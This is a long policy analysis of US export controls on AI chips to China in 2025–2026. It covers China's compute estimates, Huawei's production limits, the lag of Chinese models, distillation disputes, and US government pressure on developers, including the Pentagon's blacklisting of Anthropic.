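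The withdrawal of the diffusion rule left some exporters wondering whether the 2023 requirement on Chinese-owned companies abroad had lapsed with it, because the rule had moved that requirement to a different part of the regulations. In May 2026, a year later, BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirmed that the requirement had applied all along.

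### Sales to China resume

In April 2025 the Trump administration stopped sales of the H20, the chip Nvidia had built to comply with the rules. Nvidia told investors that the government was worried about the chips ending up in a Chinese supercomputer. The administration reversed itself in July. *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China* (Becher, 2025) says the reversal followed intense lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick linked the change to a trade deal over rare-earth magnets and argued that Chinese developers should stay dependent on American technology. In August the government said it would take 15% of the revenue from the resumed sales. The same terms applied to AMD, which got similar permission for its MI308 chip.

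President Trump went further in December 2025, deciding to let Nvidia sell the H200 to China in return for a 25% cut of the sales. The H200 has the same TPP as the H100, nearly seven times that of the H20, and considerably faster memory than either. Trump argued that the sales would support American jobs and keep the country's lead in AI, since Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips were not part of the deal.

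BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put the decision into effect on 15 January. It moved chips with a TPP below 21,000 and total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. The H200 qualifies, with a TPP of 15,832 and bandwidth of 4,800 gigabytes per second, but Nvidia's B200, a Blackwell chip, does not because its TPP is roughly 36,000. The bandwidth limit addresses the gap in the TPP measure that the H20 had exposed.

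BIS said the change would secure the benefits of American leadership in AI, which is hard to reconcile with its reasoning in 2022. The conditions on these exports do more to protect American supply than to limit what a Chinese developer can do with an H200 once it arrives. An exporter must certify that American customers will not wait longer for their orders, and that the Chinese order will not take factory capacity from chips for the United States. Total shipments of a product to China may not exceed half the number shipped to American customers. The Chinese buyer must screen anyone who uses the chips remotely, and an independent American laboratory must test samples from each shipment in the United States.

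The testing requirement also means that the chips, which TSMC makes in Taiwan, pass through the United States. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, but the government can tax imports. The day before the rule took effect, Trump put a 25% tariff on certain advanced chips entering the country, including the H200.

The new policy covers only exports from the United States to users in China and Macau. A Chinese company that wants H200s for a subsidiary in Malaysia, for example, still faces a presumption of denial, so on paper it has a better chance of getting the chips into China than into its own data centre abroad.

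### The November 2026 rule on rented chips

On 16 November 2026 BIS filed a rule to close the rental gap, and it took effect three days later. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre outside the United States if the sender knows that the centre will provide "a significant volume of computing power" to certain companies. These are companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in Macau or any country under a US arms embargo, including China. BIS will review applications case by case. It justified the rule by citing the risk that such companies would use rented chips to train and run advanced models for weapons development, cyber-espionage and disinformation.

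"Significant" means more than 12 million TPP in total, or about 758 H100s, which is far too few to train a frontier model from scratch. Morrison Foerster explains that the rule adds together data centres that share work as one system, so an operator can't stay below the limit by splitting a Chinese customer's computing across several sites. The rule exempts "commercial recommender systems", such as those that choose what an online shop or social network shows its users. BIS considers these less of a threat, though the chips that run them could also train a language model.

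The requirement still applies after the chips arrive. An operator that bought them for other customers needs a licence before it starts renting more than the threshold amount to Chinese companies. Operators that were already doing so before the rule came out have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence, or they may lose access to future exports. BIS is taking public comments until 19 January and could still change the details.

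BIS also added a licence requirement for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where it sees a high risk that buyers will pass them on. Companies with an American parent are exempt if the exporter reports the shipments. BIS threatened governments that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and tighter export rules. The agency made it harder for Chinese chip designers to get advanced processors made at foreign factories, and it formally rescinded the diffusion rule.

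The rule's legal basis may be its weakest part. BIS still regulates the chips, not the rental service, so Wiley conclude that the rule narrows the old position but does not fully overturn it. Morrison Foerster call some of BIS's claims about the legal status of existing data centres "contestable". Congress could settle much of this by giving BIS clear authority over remote access. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to close the rental gap, the Remote Access Security Act, by 369 votes to 22.

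The Hindustan Times' *US tightens AI chip export restrictions ahead of Trump's visit to China* (2026) reported that the administration was divided over how to regulate overseas chip sales. Commerce's announcement pointedly credited the Treasury and the National Security Council with writing the rule. The rule came just after Huang resigned from Nvidia over reports about personal conduct, including a relationship with someone suspected of ties to Chinese intelligence. Huang disputes that the person is a Chinese asset. Dille's *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (2026) called the rule the first policy response to the scandal, but Wiley describes it as "long-awaited", so the scandal probably affected its timing more than its content.

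The two rules of 2026 have opposing effects. If Nvidia had shipped a million H200s to American customers, it could apply to send 500,000 to China. Those chips would have about 660 times the computing power that triggers the rental rule. Approving such sales would undo much of what an administration gained by policing rentals. How far the controls hold China back therefore depends heavily on individual licensing decisions, which an administration can change without rewriting the rules.

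### Smuggling and enforcement

Buyers can evade any licence policy by lying about where the chips are going. Data-centre processors are small, valuable and easy to resell, and smugglers can pass them through a series of companies in countries where officials give the paperwork little scrutiny.

In December 2025 the US Justice Department announced that a Texas company, Hao Global, and its owner had pleaded guilty in a scheme to export at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s. Prosecutors said people in the wider network replaced Nvidia's labels with those of an invented company. On the day of the announcement, Trump decided to let Nvidia sell H200s to China. A month earlier, prosecutors in Florida had charged four people with sending chips to China through Malaysia and Thailand. The prosecutors alleged that 400 A100s got through before investigators stopped two later shipments of H100s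 and H200s.

These cases show that organised smuggling happens, but they cover only the smugglers who got caught. It is also unclear how hard the government has looked. House Democrats have asked for records on whether officials mishandled an investigation into Megaspeed, a Singapore case involving Nvidia chips, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026).

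### China's countermeasures

China also has leverage, because it dominates the supply of several minerals needed for chips and military equipment. For example, it produces 99% of the world's primary low-purity gallium. In December 2024, it retaliated against the Biden administration's widening controls by banning exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. It suspended the ban in November 2025 as part of a trade truce, after its mineral controls had helped push Washington to back down in that year's trade war, according to The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* (2026).

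The suspension was due to end on 27 November 2026, eight days after the rental rule took effect. China's Commerce Ministry complained that the rule broke understandings between the two presidents and warned of countermeasures, but on 24 November the ministry extended the suspension. Nvidia had just brought back Huang, a leading American supporter of selling high-end chips to China, after lobbying by Trump, but The Straits Times reported no evidence that the two decisions were connected. Zhou Mi, a researcher at the ministry, said that China was being patient while Washington decided what to do, and that China's response would depend on how much the rule hurt Chinese companies. The threat of countermeasures gives Washington a reason to enforce the rule gently, or at least to hesitate before adding to it.

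Beijing has also discouraged Chinese companies from buying chips that Washington allows them to have. In July 2025, shortly after H20 sales resumed, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in the chip. Nvidia denied that it contained any "back door". In September, the Financial Times reported that the regulator had told large technology companies to stop buying another Nvidia chip made for the Chinese market. When the H200 became available in January 2026, Reuters reported first that Chinese customs officers had orders to keep it out, and then that Beijing had approved an initial batch for a few companies.

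Officials in Beijing seem to have conflicting goals. Chinese developers need more computing power now, but every Nvidia chip they buy is one fewer sale for Huawei and the other domestic chipmakers that China hopes will eventually make the American controls irrelevant.

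## What the controls have done to Chinese AI

The controls have left China with far less computing power than the United States, yet its best AI models are only months behind. Researchers broadly agree that China is short of chips, but they disagree about how many months behind its models are, and even more about how small the gap would be if Chinese companies could buy any chips they wanted.

### How much compute China has

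Analysts usually count chips in H100-equivalents. They divide a chip's peak speed by that of Nvidia's H100, so a chip half as fast counts as half. *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, an analysis in the newsletter ChinaTalk, tried to count every chip that Chinese companies could use, up to roughly the end of 2025.

| Source of compute | Median estimate (H100-equivalents) | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
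| Legal purchases from foreign companies | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500 to 1.35 million |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million |
| Chips rented in other countries | 1.03 million | 600,000 to 1.8 million |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8 million to 4.8 million |

The figure for legal purchases is the most reliable, because Nvidia and AMD report their sales to investors. However, counting in H100-equivalents understates how useful the H20 is for inference. Chinese companies bought about 1.5 million H20s, which count as only 224,000 H100-equivalents. The figures for smuggled and rented chips come from tallying the results of many thousands of simulations, each using random values for the unknowns.

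Nick Corvino, also writing for ChinaTalk, worked backwards from the computing that Chinese models need and reached nearly the same total. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because Corvino had to assume that 20% of China's chips are running at any moment, and anything from 10% to 30% is plausible. Each percentage point changes the estimate by about 186,000 H100-equivalents.

The research organisation Epoch AI has a higher estimate of smuggling than ChinaTalk. *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a median of 660,000 H100-equivalents through 2025, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Epoch AI's researchers added up the amounts in indictments and news reports, which came to almost 300,000, then adjusted for false allegations and undetected cases. They also made a separate estimate from the number of sellers in China's grey market and the amount each one sells. The result depends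 most on the detection rate, and they could only say that it probably lies between 10% and 80%. Trade records offer a partial check. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China.

According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself. This counts chips by location, so China's share excludes chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. ChinaTalk's estimate without the rented chips is similar, at about 9% of the 20 million H100-equivalents then in the world, although the two counts share some data. The United States therefore has roughly seven times as much AI compute on its soil as China. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*, Google alone owns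 about 5 million H100-equivalents, more than ChinaTalk's median estimate for all Chinese companies combined.

China's compute is also more scattered, which is a disadvantage because training a frontier model requires tens of thousands of chips working together. Liang (2026) reported in *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* that only three of the world's 60 largest AI data centres were Chinese by July 2026. One of China's biggest is Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia. Using satellite images, Cottier and Bye (2026) estimated in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* that it has about 7% of the capacity of the largest American site, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

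China has only about a seventh of the United States' AI compute, and a shortage of buildings or electricity can't explain the gap. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) puts China's data-centre capacity at over 24 gigawatts, more than 40% of the American total of 56, though both figures include ordinary data centres as well as AI ones.

Chinese companies have filled part of the gap by renting chips in overseas data centres. These supply roughly 30% of the AI computing power available to Chinese companies, according to an analyst at Hutong Research quoted in *Jensen Huang is back* (Kok, Yew and Ng, 2026). ChinaTalk's medians imply 36%. Before the November 2026 rule on rented chips, the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, projected that this overseas supply would grow from about 1 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2026 to 2.8 million a year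 later. That projected increase is about twice what Huawei will make in 2026.

### Why Huawei can't fill the gap

Anthropic has cited an analysis in which Huawei makes 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. The figures match a deliberately generous scenario in the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* (2025). That scenario assumes that Huawei makes 2 million chips in 2026 and 4 million in 2027, twice as many as in the median case. In the median case, Huawei makes under 3% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 1% in 2027.

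Epoch AI reached a similar answer in September 2026 with newer data. It expects Huawei to make 1.5 million chips in 2026, equivalent to 880,000 H100s, while Nvidia ships 5.9 million, equivalent to 23 million H100s. Huawei's computing power would be just under 4% of Nvidia's, or at most 6% at the extremes of Epoch AI's uncertainty ranges. This comparison leaves out other chipmakers in both countries, though Huawei accounts for over three-quarters of the Chinese-made compute in ChinaTalk's count.

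High-bandwidth memory is the tightest constraint. Epoch AI's breakdown of Huawei's 2026 production shows how the company copes:

| Chips | Memory |
|---|---|
| 750,000 | A slower type that is easier to get |
| 430,000 | Samsung memory stockpiled before the December 2024 controls, or smuggled in 2025 |
| 240,000 | Chinese high-bandwidth memory |
| 80,000 | Other smuggled high-bandwidth memory |

About a third of the year's chips therefore depend on foreign memory, and Epoch AI expects Huawei to use up the stockpile this year. With Chinese memory alone, Huawei's output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much memory in 2028 as China's factories could supply, its output would still be only about 11% of Nvidia's.

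Huawei's processors are also weak, largely because of the controls on chipmaking machines. China's leading chip manufacturer, SMIC, has no extreme ultraviolet machines, and its best process fits about half as many transistors into each square millimetre as the TSMC process that Nvidia is moving to. Many of Huawei's best chips in 2025 contained processors TSMC had made. Huawei's newest chip, the Ascend 950, relies much more on SMIC. Huawei made its processor smaller, probably because larger processors are more likely to contain a defect. The chip is about half as fast as the H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022.

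Huawei partly compensates by linking more chips together. Its CloudMatrix system links 384, while Nvidia's equivalent links 72. Huawei's newest chip may also match Nvidia's B300 in memory speed per dollar, which matters for inference. But linking chips doesn't solve Huawei's shortage of them, and because its software is less mature, customers probably get less than the specified performance from each chip.

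### How far behind Chinese models are

Chinese developers have released several strong models in 2026 despite the controls. In September, Everlyn and colleagues described China as being at the frontier, citing two open-weight models, Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Z.AI's GLM-5.3. They also rated ByteDance's Seedance the best video generator in the world. Z.AI released GLM-5.4 on 23 November.

Researchers have measured the American lead in different ways. Epoch AI combines models' scores on many tests into a single scale, then measures how long a Chinese model takes to match each American advance. In January 2026 it put the average delay since 2023 at seven months, with individual gaps ranging from 4 to 14 months. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's AI testing body, runs the models itself, partly on questions that are not public. In May it judged DeepSeek's V4 to be about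 eight months behind the American frontier.

Stanford University's AI Index has used ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two answers from unnamed models. The best American model's rating was 9.3% higher than the best Chinese model's in January 2024 and only 1.7% higher in February 2025. Graylin wrote in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, an essay for the Asia Society, that the American lead had shrunk from 12–14 months to two or three, but gave no method for those figures. The essay also notes that four of the six most-used models on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many models, were Chinese in April 2026. But Chinese models can cost a tenth as much as American ones, so their popularity is weak evidence that they are equally capable.

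These estimates disagree partly because they measure different things. People voting on everyday answers may not notice a difference that determines whether a model can finish a day's programming. Converting a percentage gap into months also requires knowing how fast models are improving. Developers can tune their models to well-known public tests, which makes a lagging model look closer to the leaders than it is, so tests with unpublished questions are preferable. A lag of seven or eight months therefore seems a better estimate for the first half of 2026 than two or three. It also fits Chan's testimony to a congressional committee in April that Chinese models lagged by "several months or more".

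All the estimates, however, compare only models that outsiders can use. American companies have stronger models that they have not released, and Chinese companies increasingly keep their best work private. If AI is now improving faster, as OpenAI's figures suggest, a lag of the same number of months is a bigger gap in ability than it used to be.

### Two explanations for the small gap

China is only about eight months behind the United States in AI, despite having a seventh of the compute. Anthropic argues that the shortage does hold Chinese developers back, but that two workarounds hide how much. The first is access to American chips through smuggling and overseas data centres, and the second is distillation.

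Some of the best evidence that the controls have held back Chinese AI comes from Chinese companies. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, DeepSeek has repeatedly called compute its biggest constraint, most recently in a December 2025 technical paper. Its attempt to train a new model on Huawei chips delayed the model, according to SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*. TechSpot, citing the Financial Times, reported that Alibaba and ByteDance have moved some of their most advanced training to countries such as Singapore and Malaysia, which they would be unlikely to do if Chinese chips were good enough. Their move also casts doubt on ChinaTalk's suggestion that distance makes rented chips unsuitable for large training runs.

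In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of distilling Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, which collected more than 16 million exchanges. It attributed over 13 million of them to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. Outsiders can't check the records behind these attributions, and the number of exchanges doesn't measure how much the resulting models improved. A delay at Z.AI after American companies made distillation harder is a more telling sign of how much it helps. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that Z.AI missed its November target for GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion parameters, and that one person familiar with the matter blamed the delay partly on better safeguards.

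Graylin doubts that copying explains much, arguing that most developers distil each other's models and that researchers in China publish more than 40% of the world's AI papers. Copying also runs the other way, as when Cursor, an American company, built a coding model on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. These are fair points. They show that Chinese developers have plenty of ability, which Anthropic doesn't dispute, but not how well those developers would do without American models to learn from.

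Graylin's own explanation is that the controls have backfired. The gap narrowed while Washington was tightening them, and Graylin argues that this was because scarcity forced Chinese engineers to become more efficient and pushed Chinese companies towards domestic chips. Brookings' *How overly aggressive bans on AI chip exports to China can backfire* similarly recommends selling China good chips, though not the best, so that it has less incentive to improve its own.

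The argument about efficiency has some truth. Z.AI says that a new design lets GLM-5.4, with 750 billion parameters, match models three or four times its size. But DeepSeek, the usual example, supports the argument less than people think. It trained its V3 and R1 models on the H800, which was slower than an H100 only in its links to other chips. Its engineers showed that they were good at working around those links, but not that they could do without processing power. CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* concluded that DeepSeek's success partly reflected failures in the early controls. American developers can also adopt the efficiency methods that Chinese companies publish, and they have more chips to run them on.

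The argument about domestic chips is harder to assess. The controls have given Chinese companies a reason to buy from Huawei, and a guaranteed market should help Huawei improve. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* examines a report in which the delivery company Meituan claims to have trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic chips. If that is true, large training runs are possible without Nvidia, though the number of parameters doesn't show how good the model is. But Beijing began investing heavily in chipmaking years before the controls, and memory and lithography limit production more than demand does. At least until 2028, the extra motivation seems worth much less to China than the chips it has lost.

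### Did the controls push China towards open models?

*U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026) tests whether American restrictions also changed how Chinese developers work. Its premise is that software anyone can copy, alter and run locally becomes more valuable if foreign chips and closed models become unreliable.

They counted how often people "forked" projects on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. Forking a project means copying it into your own account to work on it. They compared forking before and after four American policy events: the CHIPS Act of August 2022, which subsidised American chipmaking, and the export controls of October 2022, October 2023 and December 2024. They also compared China with the United States, and projects related to language models with other projects. The last comparison helps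 to remove changes that affected all Chinese programmers, such as a holiday.

Weekly forks of language-model projects rose by 0.143 per project in the Chinese series and by 0.012 in the American one, a difference of 0.131. The gap was largest around the time of the export controls. Jin and colleagues also found that after 2022 the number of Chinese papers on saving compute, for example by compressing models, grew relative to the American number.

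Jin and colleagues did not know where the programmers were, so they inferred it from the time of day, which is a serious weakness. They assigned every fork up to and including hour 17 to China, and the rest to the United States. GitHub records times in UTC, so unless they converted them, the "Chinese" series runs from 8am to 2am in Beijing but also includes the European working day and the morning in New York. A rise in that series could come from programmers in Berlin or Bangalore. DeepSeek also released V3 in the weeks after the December 2024 controls, and that release would have attracted programmers even without the controls. The research measure compares numbers of papers rather than shares, so growth in China's overall output of AI papers would push it up.

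Jin and colleagues call their results "consistent with" a response to the controls, and the evidence supports little more than that. Graylin agrees that the controls have backfired but attributes the open releases to commercial motives. Alibaba wanted customers for its cloud service, DeepSeek wanted to attract researchers and MiniMax wanted outside developers to build on its models.

Most econometric work on the controls concerns technology in general. Jin and colleagues cite Han, Jiang and Mei's *Mapping US–China technology decoupling* (2024) as evidence that American restrictions appear to have encouraged China to replace foreign technology with its own. But a company can replace a foreign product with a worse domestic one, so this doesn't show whether Chinese AI is better or worse off.

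### Why nobody knows what would have happened otherwise

Measuring the effect of the controls requires knowing how good Chinese models would be without them, which no one can observe. The first rule came out in October 2022, and ChatGPT started a worldwide rush into AI less than two months later, so any change in Chinese AI since then could be a result of either.

Nvidia earned 20–25% of its revenue from China before the controls, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. By a rough calculation, if China bought a fifth of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to ship in 2026, it would gain 4.6 million H100-equivalents in one year, far more than ChinaTalk thinks it had accumulated in total.

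But Chinese companies might not have been able to afford a fifth of Nvidia's shipments, which is about 1.2 million chips. At $40,000 each, Epoch AI's approximate price for a B300, they would cost around $47 billion. Alibaba, one of the largest spenders, plans to invest about $53 billion in AI over three years, according to Chan, while four American companies planned to spend $650 billion in 2026 alone. Chan therefore attributes the shortage of compute to limited capital as well as to the controls. The two are difficult to separate, because a company without enough chips can't serve many customers, which makes it harder to raise money. China's six leading AI companies earn only about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined, and the chip shortage is probably part of the reason.

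Beijing has also kept chips out. Nvidia has stopped shipping H200s to China despite having some American licences, and Kok and colleagues cite a Reuters report that the Chinese authorities withheld approval for about 600,000 to enter from Hong Kong. Those would have added about two-thirds as much compute as the chips Huawei will make this year. China chose this part of the shortage, though it might have let the chips in if the controls had not led it to distrust American suppliers.

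The controls may also have increased the American stock of chips. The Institute for Progress points out that Nvidia's older and newer chips compete for the same memory and factory capacity, so when supplies are tight, making H200s for China means making fewer of the newest chips for everyone else. A comparison of the two countries' stocks would therefore include both the effect on China and the effect on the US.

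Export controls also take time to affect models, because developers keep using chips for years after buying them. A narrowing gap between US and Chinese models up to 2025 doesn't show that strict controls fail, since Chinese companies could legally buy H800s or H20s for most of that time.

The controls have probably cut China's compute by a large amount and slowed the progress of its models by a smaller, unknown amount. The evidence that they cut compute is strong. To judge the effect on models, researchers have had to rely on what companies say and on a few delays that might have had several causes.

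### The first weeks after the November 2026 rule

The rule on rented chips is a better test than most because it suddenly restricted a source of compute that Chinese companies were counting on. On 18 November, a day before the rule took effect, Tencent's president, Martin Lau, told investors that the company might need longer to develop a future generation of its Hunyuan model. "It sets everyone back in China," Lau said. The next day Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said his company could scale back its long-term target for building data centres. EconoTimes' *Chinese AI model development slows as US chip curbs tighten* (2026) adds that Alibaba expects its cloud business to grow more slowly in the coming year and to return to its previous pace in 2028.

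Suppliers and lenders reacted quickly too. An analyst at Maybank told Kok and colleagues that at least two of Nvidia's server partners had suspended deliveries to customers in South-East Asia. Bankers paused work on a $480 million loan for Nvidia chips at a Malaysian data centre that would serve ByteDance. Some Asian data centres have begun approaching American customers to replace Chinese ones, and the price of renting a B300 fell 7% in under four weeks, from $7.72 an hour at the end of October to $7.19, as The Business Times reported. If American companies take over those chips, the rule will widen the gap by adding to America's computing power as well as reducing China's.

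The companies that lose access will struggle to find replacements at home. SMIC is running at 98% of capacity, and buyers such as DeepSeek face waits of more than a year for the latest Chinese chips. The Maybank analyst expects Baidu, Tencent and Alibaba to cope best because they already own data centres in China. Start-ups such as Moonshot and MiniMax may have to rent from these rivals. Moonshot usually puts out a major release every six months, but people familiar with the company told reporters that the gap could grow to a year or more if it lost all its overseas computing. Z.AI had hoped to finish GLM-5.5 by the end of the year but may now have to wait until the first quarter of 2027 or later.

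Ahmed (2026) suggested in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models could fall as much as nine months behind, which would be only slightly worse than the government's estimate for DeepSeek in May.

So far these are mostly forecasts. Data centres that were already serving Chinese customers still have time to get a licence, so many of the chips are presumably still running. Executives also have reasons to stress the damage, since doing so gives investors an explanation for slow progress and strengthens the case for relief from either government. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* noted that American companies tightened their defences against distillation at about the same time. If Chinese models do fall further behind in 2027, it will be hard to separate the effect of losing chips from the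 effect of losing American models to copy.

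## How national competition reaches American and allied developers

The chip controls directly restrict Chinese developers. American developers feel the rivalry mainly through their own government, which can give them permits and contracts, spare them regulation and punish them for refusing its terms. But they also compete with each other, so some of the pressure they blame on China would exist without Chinese competition.

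### Public money, power and permits

In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to reach artificial general intelligence first, as Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung recount in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026). The government funded the original Manhattan Project, but private companies pay for nearly all frontier AI. The Pentagon's AI budget request for 2024 was only $1.8 billion, up from about $800 million in 2021, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. Most federal subsidies have gone to chip factories under the CHIPS Act of 2022.

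Government help matters more for electricity and building permits, which companies can't simply buy. In July 2025, on the day the White House published the AI Action Plan, President Trump signed an order to speed up federal permits for data centres that need more than 100 megawatts and to offer them federal land. Anthropic had asked for similar help that March. It warned that developers might have to move abroad if the United States could not meet their energy needs, and that authoritarian governments were already courting them (Abiri, 2025, *Mutually Assured Deregulation*).

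The AI Now Institute's *AI Arms Race 2.0* argues that the race with China used to serve mainly as a reason not to regulate, but is now also used to justify investment, subsidies and export controls that favour the dominant firms. These policies don't force a developer to hurry, since a company could accept a permit and still train its next model slowly. But once it has committed tens of billions of dollars to a data centre, it needs paying customers, and a delayed model brings in no revenue.

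### Military demand

For years, defence companies have used the rivalry with China to sell AI to the Pentagon. Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times more than the United States on AI, and that whichever country brought AI into warfare fastest would win. Scale won a $249 million Pentagon deal in 2022. Palantir, which made similar arguments, has contracts worth up to $10 billion, according to Transformer.

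Frontier developers were slower to take military work but are now more willing. In 2018 Google promised not to use AI for weapons. It dropped that promise in February 2025, arguing in a post that democracies should lead the global competition in AI. In *How a surge in defence and dual-use technology investment*, Bego (2026) identifies the rise of "patriotic tech", along with the blurring of civilian and military work, as one of the trends reshaping the AI race.

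### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The agreement prohibited using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), these limits were only contractual, because Anthropic could not see how the military used its models or block a particular use.

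That autumn the Pentagon asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and that surveillance law did not account for what AI could do. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that every Pentagon contract for AI services include an "any lawful use" clause.

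On 24 February Hegseth told Anthropic's leaders that the Pentagon had many other vendors who had never raised such concerns. He gave them three days to accept. If they refused, he would declare the company a supply-chain risk, a label that lets the government shut a supplier out of defence contracts. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic provide its services without the restrictions. Anthropic refused. On 27 February Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with it. No American company had received the supply-chain label before, according to Mayer Brown's *Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation Takes Effect* (2026).

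Hegseth had used two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts, which reached opposite conclusions. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin ruled on 27 August that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for publicly criticising it. By then the government had largely abandoned its claim that Anthropic had a back door into models the military was using. It also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Lin struck down one of the two designations, along with the government-wide ban and the contractor boycott, but noted that the Pentagon was free to choose its own suppliers.

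On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two to one. The majority took seriously Hegseth's warning that "overly constrained AI models" could shut down in the middle of a military operation (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling leaves American companies open to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). Morse expects the court to agree, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026). The case was still open in mid-November (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*).

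The dispute was about who decides how the American military uses AI, and competition with China was at most a background issue. It was also about limits on use, which are different from a slowdown. A developer that spends an extra six months testing a model does not deny the government anything it already had. Still, the same threats could work against a developer that withheld a finished model the military wanted. Judge Lin's ruling protects a company's right to criticise the government but doesn't entitle it to government business.

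The episode also shows that the size of a contract is a poor measure of the government's power over a developer. Anthropic's agreement was worth at most $200 million, but the company says the designation has cost it billions in lost business. Yet Anthropic did not give in, and the government is still discussing using its Mythos model in sensitive work. A developer also has some bargaining power when officials badly want its model. That power presumably shrinks when a domestic competitor offers an equally good model without the conditions, as Hegseth's remark about other vendors implied.

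### Lighter regulation

Some argue that regulation helps China by slowing American developers. President Trump acted on this argument in January 2025, during his first week back in office, by revoking President Biden's executive order on AI. Biden's order had required developers of the most powerful models to share the results of their safety tests with the government. Trump's replacement order called for a plan to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance", and the White House described Biden's requirements as a threat to American technological leadership.

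In May 2025 the House passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. Its supporters warned that the United States would otherwise lose the race to China. Senator Ted Cruz said the way to win was to out-innovate China, not to "saddle AI developers with European-style regulations". The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. That December Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

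The argument has therefore persuaded the White House more than it has persuaded the Senate. It is also hard to tell when the argument changes the result. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required safety testing of powerful models before release. A website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz warned that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, but his main stated reason was that it singled out the largest models regardless of how risky their uses were. A year later he signed a weaker law that requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents.

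The argument is persuasive partly because of what legislators already believe. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), a study of congressional hearings in 2023 and 2024, uses the term "AI nationalism" for the belief that American companies are doing necessary work by building technology that carries American values and serves American interests. A senator who believes this would see a rule that delays OpenAI as harmful to the country as well as to the company.

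Deregulation under Trump removed the prospect of a federal rule that would slow all American developers together, though none of the rules he revoked had limited how fast a company could train models. Without a shared rule, a company that wants to slow down has to do so alone or persuade its competitors to join it.

### Allies

American allies take part in the chip controls and buy American AI, but they also want their own AI industries. In April 2025 the European Commission said that the European Union would become a global leader in AI and needed to be more competitive. That November it proposed delaying the duties that the EU's AI Act places on "high-risk" uses, such as software that screens job applicants, from August 2026 to as late as December 2027. It presented the delay as part of an effort to make European companies more competitive, but also noted that the technical standards companies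 needed were not ready.

The US government had been pushing in the same direction. In Paris in February 2025, Vice President Vance warned European governments that excessive regulation could kill the AI industry. But the delay left in place the Act's separate duties on developers of general-purpose models, which began to apply in August 2025, so it helps European employers and banks more than it helps OpenAI or Google.

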